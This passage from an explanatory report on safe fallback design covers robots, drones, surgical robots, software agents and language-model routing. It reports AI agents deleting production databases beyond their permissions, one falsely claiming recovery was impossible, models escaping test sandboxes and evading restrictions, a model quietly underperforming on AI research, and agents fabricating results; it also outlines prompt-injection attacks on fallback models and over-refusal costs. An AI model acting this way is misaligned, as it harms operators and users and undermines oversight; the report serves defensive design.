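| Let the joints yield | 3,138 N | 56% |
| Learned fall | 1,279 N | 0.7% |

The learned fall reduced contact force by 68% compared with continuing to walk, which is the paper's headline result, and by 59% compared with letting the joints yield, a more realistic alternative. On a real G1 robot, it reduced peak impulse, which measures force over a short time, by 22% compared with yielding joints. The method works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground, although some of the worst falls happen on stairs and ledges.

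Meng and colleagues trained the robot to protect itself, but the training did not account for people nearby. A robot that throws out an arm to save its head might hit someone. Prather and Keller suggest that a humanoid near a person should adopt a pose from which it would fall away from them. Their example of a safety zone is a circle with a radius equal to the robot's height, adjusted for its direction of movement. For the average humanoid, that is at least 1.63 metres in every direction before any adjustment. Padding works even after the computer fails. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) combined it with learned falling so that the protected parts hit the ground first, and the robot went through repeated falls without structural damage.

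There is no finished safety standard for these machines. ISO lists ISO 25785-1, on industrial robots that actively keep their balance, as a committee draft under review. Novanta, a company that takes part in the drafting, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, which would put publication around mid-2028. The draft covers workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it would not apply to a humanoid in a home or shop. It leaves the integration of robots into particular applications to a second part.

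### Drones that lose their link

A drone with several rotors falls if its motors stop, but it can usually still fly if it loses the radio link to its pilot. The autopilot can hover, return, land or deliberately end the flight.

| Choice | What it needs | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hover | A known position and spare battery | The battery runs down, or the drone blocks other aircraft |
| Return | A known position, a clear route and enough battery | The drone hits an obstacle or runs out of charge on the way |
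| Land | Suitable ground below | The drone comes down on water, a road or people |
| End the flight | An empty area below | The drone or its wreckage hits someone |

A drone can sensibly start by hovering for a few seconds, or circling if it has fixed wings, because the link may come back. But each minute of waiting uses charge the drone may need to get home.

Wind can make the return take much longer than the outward flight. Suppose a drone flies at 12 m/s through the air and has travelled 1.5 km with an 8 m/s wind behind it. The outward flight took 75 seconds at 20 m/s over the ground. The return, at 4 m/s, takes 375 seconds. If the autopilot reserved only as much battery as the outward flight used, the drone would run out with four-fifths of the return still to go. Many drones also climb before returning, to clear trees and buildings, but a drone inspecting the underside of a bridge could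 hit the bridge if it did this. If the drone took off from a boat that has since moved, its recorded home position may be open water.

Landing immediately avoids the flight home but puts the drone down wherever it is. This may be the best remaining choice if satellite positioning has also failed, because the drone cannot then hold its position accurately or find its way home. A downward camera, if it still works, could help the drone avoid people and water.

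Ending the flight makes sense when the drone is out of control and heading for somewhere worse, such as a crowd or an airport. If a 2 kg drone cuts its motors at 50 metres, it hits the ground at about 31 m/s with 981 joules of energy, ignoring air resistance. A parachute that slows it to 5 m/s reduces the energy to 25 joules, but the descent then takes about 10 seconds, and an 8 m/s wind carries the drone 80 metres in that time. If the drone is over an empty field with a busy road downwind, it might be better to let it drop without a parachute.

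### Surgical robots

In robot-assisted surgery, a surgeon usually controls instruments that pass through small cuts in the patient. If the system has a fault, it should generally hold still at first, because a sudden movement could cut or tear tissue. But the patient's breathing can move organs near the diaphragm by a centimetre or more, so an instrument that grips an organ and stays rigid may injure it. Letting go is also dangerous if the instrument is clamping a cut artery.

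The same fault can call for opposite responses. Suppose, for illustration, that opening a clamp on an artery causes 50 units of harm, while keeping it closed causes 1 unit per minute. If the surgical team needs four minutes to put on another clamp, keeping the first one closed causes only 4 units. For jaws pulling on a moving organ, releasing might cause 1 unit and holding 2 units per minute, so holding becomes worse after half a minute.

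The robot may be unable to tell which of these its jaws are doing. A reasonable default is to keep the jaws as they are, limit how hard the arm resists movement, and alert the team. Staff then need a way to open the jaws and remove the instruments by hand, even with no power, so they can finish the operation. Tools that cut or heat tissue are simpler. The system can switch off the heat at once because nothing in the patient depends on it for support.

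### Finding what the power holds up

Before deciding what to switch off, a designer should identify whether the system is holding up a load, supporting a patient or keeping itself balanced. Something else must take over that job before the power goes off, and it must not depend on the part that failed.

| System | What it holds up | What to stop first | What can take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | A load | Movement | Joint brakes and a grip that stays closed without power |
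| Humanoid | Its own body | Walking and lifting | A sitting or kneeling posture |
| Drone | Its own weight | The mission | The ground, or a parachute |
| Surgical robot | Tissue or a clamped vessel | Cutting and heating | The surgical team |

If nothing can take over when the power is cut, the power has to stay on, and the system needs a backup supply and a second way to control it. Any mechanism that can take over, such as a brake, needs regular checks. If the motors normally do all the holding, a worn brake might go unnoticed for months and then let the arm sink the first time somebody cuts the power.

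Cutting the power immediately can still be right when the machine is doing something more dangerous than falling, for example if a humanoid is crushing somebody or thrashing out of control. Designers should therefore keep an immediate cut-off but make the controlled stop easier to reach. Otherwise, a worker who presses the nearest red button may bring the robot down on the person they are trying to protect.

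## Software agents: restricting tools and stopping in the middle of a task

Stopping a software agent in the middle of a task can leave the work half done, so designers need modes that limit the agent's access without stopping it, and a way to end a task that has already started.

### A ladder of modes

| Mode | What remains useful | What harm remains |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | Everything | Everything |
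| Approval for irreversible actions | All reversible work, without delay | Bad edits, and bad requests that a person approves |
| Work in an isolated copy | Doing and testing the whole task | Leaks of copied data, and errors that reach the live system with the finished work |
| Drafts only | Replies, code and plans for people to use | Wrong or misleading drafts |
| Read only | Searching, answering questions, diagnosing faults | Leaks and wrong answers |
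| Stopped, with logs kept | A record of what the agent did | Unfinished work, and private data in the logs |

Requiring approval interrupts little work when irreversible actions are rare. If 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible, as Anthropic estimated, an agent would request approval about eight times in 1,000 calls. However, people who approve many requests may stop reading them. The mode also depends on a complete list of irreversible actions, because an agent won't request approval for an action that nobody listed.

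An agent working in an isolated copy of a database can delete every record without hurting anyone. The danger comes when somebody moves the result into the live system. If staff change 50 live records while the agent works, replacing the live database with the copy erases those 50 changes, so only the agent's changes should be transferred. A copy of real customer data is also as sensitive as the original.

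A drafts-only agent saves its proposals as drafts, which have no effect until a person uses them. If it writes 200 customer replies a day, 4% of them are wrong, and staff catch three-quarters of the errors, two wrong replies a day still reach customers. If the fault that triggered the fallback raises the error rate to 20%, that number rises to ten, even if staff check just as carefully. Drafts-only mode is therefore more suitable when the agent's tools are in doubt than when the model is.

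An agent with read-only access can still leak data if it can fetch web pages. The order of the ladder can be wrong for this kind of harm. An isolated copy with invented customers and no network connection has no real data to leak, so it is safer in this respect than read-only access to the real records. A designer should choose the mode that fits the fault instead of always moving one step down.

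### Enforcing limits outside the model

A limit on an agent is more reliable if the agent lacks the means to break it. An agent that is only told "do not change the live database" is not in read-only mode, because the model may misread the instruction, give more weight to finishing its task, or follow a hostile instruction from a document.

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, who runs the software community SaaStr. According to Lemkin's posts, reproduced by LatestLY, this happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible, but the rollback worked. An agent's own account is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether its damage is permanent.

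Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible". Fortune (2025) lists the company's changes as automatic separation of development and production databases, a better rollback system, and a planning-only mode. Two of these changes don't depend on the agent following a code freeze. Separating the databases gives the agent an isolated copy, and the planning-only mode is close to a drafts-only mode.

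The deletion of PocketOS's database in April 2026 shows how an agent can have more access than anyone intended. The Verge reports that the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It used an access token it had found, and the company hadn't realised how much the token allowed. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane, 2026), the founder's account, adds that the agent afterwards listed the safety rules it had violated. If that is right, nothing enforced those rules. Switching the agent's usual login to read-only mode would not have prevented the deletion either, because the token would still have worked.

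A designer can enforce a mode in two places. The first is the tool server, the program that receives the agent's calls and carries them out. It stores the current mode and checks every call against it. The second is the credential that the server uses. In read-only mode, the credential should belong to an account that the database doesn't allow to write, so that a write the server allows by mistake still fails. The agent should not be able to see the credential or change the mode. Switching to read-only mode also has to close existing connections, since any that the agent opened with write access may keep it.

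Anthropic began relying on several layers of defence after its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Anthropic concludes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely depended on one layer, the configuration of the test environment. It added a classifier that detects attempts to escape, blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. It also asked outside testers to block internet access by default, keep the keys to the model's interface outside the test environment, and verify the configuration before every evaluation.

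Two of its other recommendations apply to fallbacks generally. One is to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"). A false claim may have led Claude to doubt that the systems it encountered were real. The other is to confirm that the task can be completed, because agents often look for another way when it can't be or when a target is offline. A fallback can easily make a task impossible by removing a tool without changing the goal. The designer should therefore change the task as well, and tell the agent that reporting unfinished work is acceptable.

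Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes further cases. Claude had acted on real websites in ways it should not have, and often worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and considered the behaviour much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

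Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reports that the suspension will last until the company can guarantee control of its agents. This restriction is a fallback mode for a whole category of work. Evaluations can continue on saved pages, though they will presumably reveal less about how a model behaves on the live web.

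### What agents do when a tool fails

A restricted agent will run into refusals and missing tools, so how it responds affects how well the fallback works. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on 30 tasks involving real files, databases, a local web server and a command line. The researchers injected nine kinds of fault and compared each final answer with the correct one. Across 2,100 runs, the agents' success rates ranged from 19% to 68%. Depending on the agent, 6% to 26% of runs ended in a fabrication, meaning the agent stated a wrong or unsupported result as fact.

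The kind of fault mattered more than the choice of agent. These are the pooled results for five of the nine:

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only part of the data returned | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

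In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750. Agents seldom checked such results. In 91% of the runs where a tool returned partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the call at most once.

A fallback should refuse a request openly instead of quietly returning partial results. If a designer filters sensitive customer records out of what an agent can see, the agent may count the remaining customers and report that number as the total. It is less likely to make this mistake if it receives an error message that the full list is unavailable.

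*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) found a similar pattern in 1,920 trials with six models. Agents treated a result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when a tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials without an injected fault, partly because the test environments produced some real errors. Asking agents in the prompt to check each result made no difference.

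Of the faults Kraishan tested, a missing tool is the closest to a fallback that removes a capability. When a tool was unavailable for a single call, 39.9% of trials ended in the same state as a fault-free run. Two fault-free runs of the same task agreed 63.3% of the time, so the missing tool clearly reduced agreement. Timeouts, renamed parameters and wrong values had no clear effect on this measure.

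A larger model may not cope better when tools fail. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, tested an open model in two sizes, 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, in three software frameworks. They based their mix of faults on discussions in 1,774 public projects that provide tools for agents. Across 1,350 runs, some without faults for comparison, faults lowered the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and the larger model kept no greater share of its original score. About 91% of the injected faults were permanent, because people mostly report lasting problems, so the test was harsher than typical use.

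Retrying helps with some faults but not others. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) ran five agents through 120 scenarios. The best agent passed 105 and the weakest passed 77. Automatic retries raised the weakest agent's success on timeouts from 3 cases in 10 to all 10, but its success on stale data stayed at 3 or 4 in 10 with every remedy the researchers tried. In one scenario, a tool was asked for India's current population and returned the 2011 census figure. Three of the five agents presented the figure as current, although the tool's response included the year.

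Software can catch some of these errors afterwards. Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor that used ordinary code to check whether the values in an answer appeared in the tools' output or followed from it. A second, stronger model also monitored the agent's steps. Together they raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and lowered fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. An early version that only asked a model whether an answer was fabricated did badly, rejecting 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones. Even the better monitor may miss a total that correctly adds up an incomplete set of rows, so the tool needs to report how many rows there should be.

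Most of the agents in these experiments used small or older models, and the best current ones may fail less often. But DeepSeek-V4, the most accurate agent that Kaynar and colleagues tested, still fabricated answers in 27.2% of its partial-data runs.

### A contract for each tool

Designers can decide in advance what an agent may do when each tool fails. The following contract is for the office agent.

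| Tool | After a timeout | If the data are stale | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read records | Retry three times, then report the record as unavailable | Give the date with the answer | Report the refusal |
| Edit records | Check whether the edit went through before retrying | Fetch the latest version or cancel | Save the edit as a draft for staff |
| Issue refunds | Look up the original request and never create a second one | Don't pay | Pass the case to staff |
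| Send outside email | Check the sent folder and ask staff if it is unclear | Hold the message | Keep the draft and use no other channel |
| Delete records | Check whether the record still exists, then ask staff | Don't delete | End the task and alert staff |

An agent should usually retry a read that times out. If each retry has a 50% chance of success, as it did for the temporary faults in Kaynar and colleagues' experiment, three retries leave a 12.5% chance of failure. But if 200 agents each make all four attempts, a struggling service receives 800 requests instead of 200. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* therefore recommends an automatic cutoff for each outside service. In its example, the cutoff starts after a 50% error rate within 60 seconds or five timeouts in a row, and a test call is then made every 30 seconds. All agents should be able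 to read the cutoff's state, and the system should tell users when a fallback has lowered the quality of their answers.

A timeout when writing is harder to handle because the agent can't tell from the timeout whether the action went through. Suppose 1,000 refunds of £50 time out, but 400 of them went through. If the agent sends all 1,000 again, it overpays customers by £20,000.

The tool server should check for stale data, since agents often miss it. The server can compare the age of each item with a limit, such as five minutes for an account balance and a month for a postal address, and return an error if the item is too old. The error makes the failure explicit, and agents in Kraishan's trials noticed explicit failures 91.3% of the time, compared with 58.8% for stale data.

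The error also has to distinguish a temporary fault from a refusal, because the contract requires a different response to each. Many tools don't do this. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) cites an audit in which structured error fields flagged 18 of 21 deliberate failures but never included a cause or a fix. It also cites a test on database queries in which raw error messages worked about as well as more detailed feedback. A short code such as "temporary" or "forbidden" may therefore be enough.

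Researchers disagree on what an agent should do after a refusal. Kaynar and colleagues gave every task an alternative route and counted a valid workaround as a success. Mazumder and Lia passed an agent only if it reported the refusal and did not try to get round it. A fallback mode should use the stricter standard, because the refusal may be a limit the operator has just imposed. A company that chose its agents by how often they recover from faults could end up with the ones most likely to evade restrictions. The contract can avoid this by listing the permitted alternatives. For example, it could let the agent use last night's copy of the main customer database if the database times out, but not if it refuses access.

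Refusing tool calls reduces how much work agents get done. In *AgentCE-Bench* (2026), randomly rejecting one tool call in ten noticeably lowered agents' performance.

### Why an abrupt stop leaves damage

A database can group several changes into a transaction, which takes effect either completely or not at all. If an agent stops partway through one, the database discards the changes. But many tasks involve several systems that share no transaction. If an agent takes £50 from an account in one system and stops before adding it to an account in another, the money is in neither account.

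Locks are another common problem. A program locks a record or a file so that nothing else can change it at the same time. Databases normally release their own locks when a connection closes, but a lock made by creating a file or marking a record "in use" stays until someone removes it. An agent that stopped hours ago may then still prevent staff from editing a customer's details.

Stopping an agent midway may also leave something switched off, such as a website or a backup schedule, that the agent intended to switch back on at the end. Ending the agent's process doesn't cancel a job it has already scheduled for midnight or stop other programs it has started.

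### Preparing a task for interruption

A checkpoint is a saved record of a task's progress. The agent's software should write one entry before each step and another after it. If it wrote only the second, a crash between the action and the entry would make a completed step look as if it had never begun. If the recovery software finds a first entry without a second, it should check what happened.

Engineers call an action idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Setting a balance to £80 is idempotent, but subtracting £20 from it is not. Giving each payment a unique request number makes it safe to repeat. If the service receives the same number again, it returns the first result and moves no money, which would prevent the £20,000 of double refunds.

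A compensating action makes up for a completed step, as a refund does for a charge. Recovery software normally runs these actions in reverse order so that it doesn't remove something a later step still depends on. Compensating actions can fail, so they should be safe to repeat. Some steps have only a weak remedy, such as a correction sent after a wrong email, so they should come as late in the task as possible.

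A wind-down period is a short, fixed time in which the system brings a task to a tidy stopping point. It needs permission for a few specific actions, such as releasing a lock or restarting a service, and a deadline after which it ends regardless. A lock that expires automatically is a useful backup if the wind-down fails. But a stalled agent may resume after its lock has expired and another program has taken over. The database can guard against this by numbering each lock and rejecting writes that carry an old number.

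### A database migration stopped at step 3 of 5

Suppose the records agent is moving 100,000 customer records from an old database to a new one. All the figures here are illustrative. The plan has five steps:

1. Save a backup and test that it can be restored.
2. Lock the old database and put the customer app into maintenance mode, so that nobody changes a record during the move.
3. Copy the records in 100 batches of 1,000, at six seconds per batch.
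4. Compare the two databases and connect the app to the new one, which takes two minutes.
5. End maintenance mode and release the lock.

The service that checks the agent's permissions fails during batch 61. The customer app is offline, the old database is locked, and the new one contains 60,000 records and perhaps some of the next thousand. No data has been lost, because the old database is still complete.

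| Response | Further time offline | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| End the agent's process | 180 minutes | The app stays offline until staff notice |
| Switch the agent to read only | 30 minutes | The agent can alert staff but can't restart the app |
| Let the agent finish | 6 minutes | The agent connects the app to the new database without a permission check |
| Wind down | 1 minute | Staff have to repeat the copying later |

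In the wind-down, the tool server first blocks new writes from the agent. A small recovery program then cancels batch 61 or waits a few seconds for it to end. It marks the new database as unfinished, confirms that the app is still connected to the old one, ends maintenance mode and releases the lock. Finally, it saves the log and alerts staff. The program needs its own login for these actions, one that does not depend on the permission service that has just failed.

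The agent can't safely resume from the checkpoint at batch 60 once the app is running again, because customers can change or delete any of the 60,000 records already copied. If the agent resumed at batch 61, the new database would contain old addresses and deleted customers. The simplest solution is to empty the new database and start again, which wastes six minutes of copying. If the app had stayed offline, resuming would be safe as long as the agent copied by customer number, because repeating batch 61 would then overwrite the same 1,000 records instead of adding them twice.

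Letting the agent finish can still be better than winding the task down. Winding down takes the app offline for 1 minute now and 12 more during the later attempt, while finishing takes it offline for 6. But if there is a probability q that the agent will corrupt the new database, and the repair would keep the app offline for another 600 minutes, finishing causes an average of 6 + 600q minutes of downtime. That is less than the 13 minutes for winding down only if q is below about 1.2%. The probability might be that low if a permission service has failed, but not if there are signs that someone has hijacked the agent.

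The right wind-down also depends on the step:

| Interrupted during | What the recovery program should do |
|---|---|
| Step 1 | Mark the backup as incomplete |
| Step 2 | End maintenance mode and release the lock |
| Step 3 | Set the new database aside, then do the same as in step 2 |
| Step 4 | Reconnect the app to the old database, then do the same as in step 3 |
| Step 5 | Complete the step |

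Returning to the old database stops being safe in step 5. Once maintenance mode ends, customers may save changes in the new database, and going back would lose them. The plan doesn't include deleting the old database, which staff can approve separately a few weeks later, when they are sure nobody needs it.

It would be dangerous to let an agent that is causing harm wind down its own task. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, so even one more minute of write access could be too long. The operator can avoid this danger by cutting off the agent's write access at once and leaving the recovery program to wind down the task.

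## Language models: refusing, answering in part, or passing to a weaker model

A language model without tools can still do harm by giving a dangerous answer, so the designer has to limit the answer itself. When a request looks risky, the system can refuse it, answer only the safe part, or pass it to a less capable model.

| Response | What an honest user gets | What harm remains |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Nothing, or a referral elsewhere | Whatever follows from having no answer |
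| Answer in part | General information without the working details | Details that slip through |
| Pass to a weaker model | A full answer, but perhaps a worse one | Anything the weaker model can do, plus its extra mistakes |

### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI used to train its models to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how easily this fails. They asked OpenAI's o3 model for the electrical details of igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. The model answered in full when the question read like an engineering exercise but refused when it began "Tell me how to", although both versions asked for the same information.

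Their alternative, safe-completion training, judges the answer. The model first learns from examples that reason about the safety policy and then choose a full answer, general guidance without working details, or a refusal with reasons and alternatives. In a second stage, the model writes its own answers, and two graders score each one from 0 to 1 for helpfulness, h, and safety, s. The reward is

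r = h × s

Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as pointing the user to a safer way of reaching the same goal. These illustrative scores show how the reward works for a request that could be innocent or harmful:

| Answer | h | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full details | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| General guidance | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| General guidance with one borderline detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

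The formula rewards guidance more than a bare refusal. But the last row has the highest reward, so the formula can also reward a small violation if it makes the answer helpful enough.

OpenAI also changed its policy on wrongdoing, which now depends on whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. For example, the model may give a broad overview of how car thieves operate. But it should refuse to give even general information to someone who says they want to blow up a building.

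Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The first pair differed only in safety training. The safe-completion model was safer on ambiguous requests and about as safe on the rest, and it scored more than one point higher on a four-point scale for helpfulness on malicious requests. The second pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones, but the two models also differed in many other ways.

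Part of the gain in helpfulness comes from the scoring, which gave bare refusals the lowest mark and excluded unsafe answers. Better evidence comes from people who compared answers from the first pair of models to 2,000 prompts without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model, and found the safe-completion answer more helpful 53% of the time and less helpful 30%.

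The unsafe answers were also less dangerous. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers could have done moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. However, in the first pair, the new training made the model slightly less safe on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably minor, as one would expect from a reward that tolerates small violations.

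OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the safety document published with the model, reports the same overall gains. The later *ALTSTEER* (2026) doesn't change which requests a model refuses, but adds explanations and constructive alternatives to the refusals.

### Passing the request to a weaker model

Safe completion relies on the model to limit itself, whereas routing leaves the decision to a separate classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers for signs of misuse. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes rerouting suspicious requests from GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to the less capable GPT-5.2. At first, only a test version of one program told users of the switch, although request logs also showed which model had answered.

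OpenAI runs an extra check on risky requests to GPT-5.6, and the user can wait or retry with a faster, weaker model called Luna. OpenAI says this control will not switch models silently. After repeated risky requests, OpenAI may check everything the account sends to the stronger models.

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and, for vetted users, Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic argued that an answer from its next-best model, Opus 4.8, was far better than a refusal from Fable. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* sets out the current rules for switching, and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* covers the next most capable models.

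| First model | Trigger | What happens | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Suspicious cyber activity | GPT-5.2 answers | A notice, once the program supports it |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra | Risky cyber or biology requests, or a recent history of them | Extra check, with Luna as an option | A notice about the check |
| Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Offensive cyber requests | Opus 4.8 answers | A notice and a label on the answer |
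| Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Dual-use biology, or certain work on building advanced AI | Opus 5 answers | A notice and a label on the answer |
| Opus 5.5 | Dual-use biology | Opus 5 answers | A notice and a label on the answer |
| All of these Claude models | Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | No model answers | A block |

"Dual-use" information could serve research or an attack. After a switch, the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user changes back. Users can also turn switching off, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation.

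Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 initially gave deliberately weaker help with some AI research without telling the user, which Anthropic estimated would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic's current rules list work on advanced AI among the triggers for a visible switch. The visible version is much better, because a researcher who doesn't know that an answer is deliberately poor may build on it.

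#### How often the switch is a mistake

Anthropic deliberately set its classifiers to catch some requests that are probably harmless, which its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a "safety margin". Under the rule for when to switch, a low threshold makes sense if misuse could be catastrophic and a false alarm only makes the answer slightly worse.

At launch, Anthropic said that fallbacks occurred in less than 5% of sessions. That figure includes correct blocks, so it isn't a false-positive rate, as The Hacker News (2026) points out. It is also an average across very different users. If 3% of sessions came from security and biology professionals and all of them triggered a fallback, while only 2% of other sessions did, the overall rate would still be 4.9%.

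Later announcements don't show what share of harmless requests the classifiers still catch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology fallbacks, and according to paddo's blog post on Fable 5.1, *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026), Anthropic says the cyber safeguards now block 60% fewer harmless requests, but neither figure comes with a starting rate. OpenAI said only that it expected rerouting to affect a "very small portion" of GPT-5.3-Codex traffic.

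### Whether a weaker model is safer

Routing reduces harm only if the second model can't do what the user wanted from the first. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 and several other models could identify the same ones. It then trained a classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time and sends the request to Opus 4.8. Because Opus 4.8 can also find those vulnerabilities, the fallback removes no capability in their case. The new classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests. The better argument for the switch is that the technique might have worked for other tasks that only Fable 5 could do.

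A weaker model also makes more mistakes in legitimate work. TechSpot reports that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long technical tasks. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which an earlier version of the cyber safeguards intervened, and paddo notes that none of the listed subjects was cybersecurity. Chance could account for some of the 5.1-point gap, because each score has a standard error of about two points, and the gap has a standard error of about 2.8 points if the errors are independent.

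The more serious problem is that fallback models may be easier to manipulate. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 against prompt injection with its normal safeguards on, so Opus 4.8 or another fallback model answered whenever a classifier intervened. In one test with a strong automated attacker, fallback models handled 64% of the requests. According to paddo, every successful attack was against a fallback model, and no attack succeeded in the 2,826 answers from Fable 5.1 itself. In another evaluation, 21 of the 29 successful attacks were against fallback models, including 20 against Opus 4.8.

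These results don't compare the models fairly, because the classifiers sent the most suspicious requests to the fallback models. On a separate prompt injection benchmark, 23% of runs fell back without doing any harm. But the user is exposed to the combined system, which gives the most suspicious requests to a model that attackers can sometimes manipulate. Anthropic's system card, which paddo quotes, rates Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks as "slightly less aligned" than Mythos 5.1 on its own, because the weaker models sometimes comply where Mythos would have declined.

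An attacker might even cause the switch to a weaker model. Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a fallback. Someone could put a passage about malware on a web page to trigger the switch, then add an instruction aimed at the weaker model. Anthropic's tests don't show that anyone has done this, but a designer should assume that somebody will try.

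Attackers can also use two models together. Trajectory Labs, which tests AI safeguards, sent Fable 5.1 about 6,500 requests over 74 hours and never got a working exploit from it alone. It got four by also using a second, weaker model, paddo reports. The risk therefore depends on what an attacker can do with both models, including the answers the stronger one gives freely.

A weaker model may still be a good fallback for a chatbot that only answers questions. If the system is an agent that can send email or edit files, the designer should either choose a fallback model that resists manipulation at least as well as the first or remove the riskiest tools before the switch. If neither is possible, pausing the agent is safer than letting the weaker model continue with full permissions.

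### When the first model is unavailable

Companies also switch models when their main one is down or overloaded. They usually choose the backup because it is available, fast and cheap, and it may come from another developer. An outage sends all requests to the backup, including the dangerous ones, whereas safety routing diverts only a small share.

Suppose a service receives 200 dangerous requests a day, and its main system stops 99% of them while its backup stops 60%. During a six-hour outage, about 50 dangerous requests arrive. On average, the main system would have let through 0.5 of them, but the backup lets through 20. An attacker who knows about the backup could make this worse by waiting for an outage.

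Safeguards often sit outside the model, so they don't carry over when a system passes a request to another model. Anthropic largely dealt with some issues it found in Mythos 5 by updating the system prompt, the standing instructions that its chat service gives the model. A company that uses a model outside that service may not have those instructions. It should put its own checks in front of both the main and backup models, give the backup model equivalent instructions, and test that combination before it is needed.

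The routing software also has to distinguish an outage from a refusal, and should handle each under separate rules. If it resends every unanswered request, a request that the first model blocked for safety will go to a second model that might answer it. Software that looks only for error codes can miss a refusal entirely. When Fable blocks a request from a developer's program and the developer hasn't set up a fallback, Anthropic returns the code for a successful call, along with a reason for stopping. The program may then show its user a blank answer.

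Backups may also have to run for much longer than their designers expected. On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic suspended it for everyone because new US export controls barred foreign nationals from using it and the company couldn't reliably check nationality. Access returned on 1 July. A customer who had chosen a backup for a one-hour outage would have depended on it for nearly three weeks.

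### What refusing costs

A refusal denies help to honest users as well as attackers. After Fable 5's launch, security researchers complained that it rejected harmless work. One said that it objected even to reading a blog post, and another that asking it to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards, according to SC Media. Anthropic had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, including everyday questions about symptoms and lab results. Users whose queries were blocked still got an answer from a weaker model, which they would not have under a policy of refusal.

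Both companies relax some restrictions for vetted professionals. OpenAI, for example, reduces classifier-based refusals for approved cyberdefenders. This does little for patients or worried parents, who won't apply for special access before asking a question.

Refusing does the most harm when the user needs to act quickly. Anthropic treats toxicology as dual-use, but a question about a dangerous dose of a common painkiller may come from a parent whose child has just swallowed some tablets. A refusal may delay the parent or lead them to think the danger isn't urgent. A good partial answer would include advice to contact a poison centre or emergency services now, without waiting for symptoms, and to have the packet ready. This advice doesn't require stating a lethal dose.

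Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 such questions, five of them from people planning harm. If full answers to those five do an average of 20 units of harm each, answering everyone does 100 units of harm. If refusal leads 2% of the other 995 people to delay treatment, and each delay does 10 units of harm, refusing everyone does 199. But if the possible misuse is a biological weapon, even one harmful answer could outweigh all the delays, so the two subjects should have different refusal policies.

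In a conversation about suicide or self-harm, a refusal can also end contact with someone who may not ask anyone else for help. A notice about a safety violation could feel like an accusation. The model should still withhold information about methods, but it can respond with concern, ask whether the person is in immediate danger, and help them reach a crisis line or someone they trust.

Partial answers need testing here too. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes validated users' fears about seeking help, even while directing them to human support. If no suitable model is available, the service can still show a fixed message with local emergency and crisis numbers.

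## How a fallback causes harm of its own

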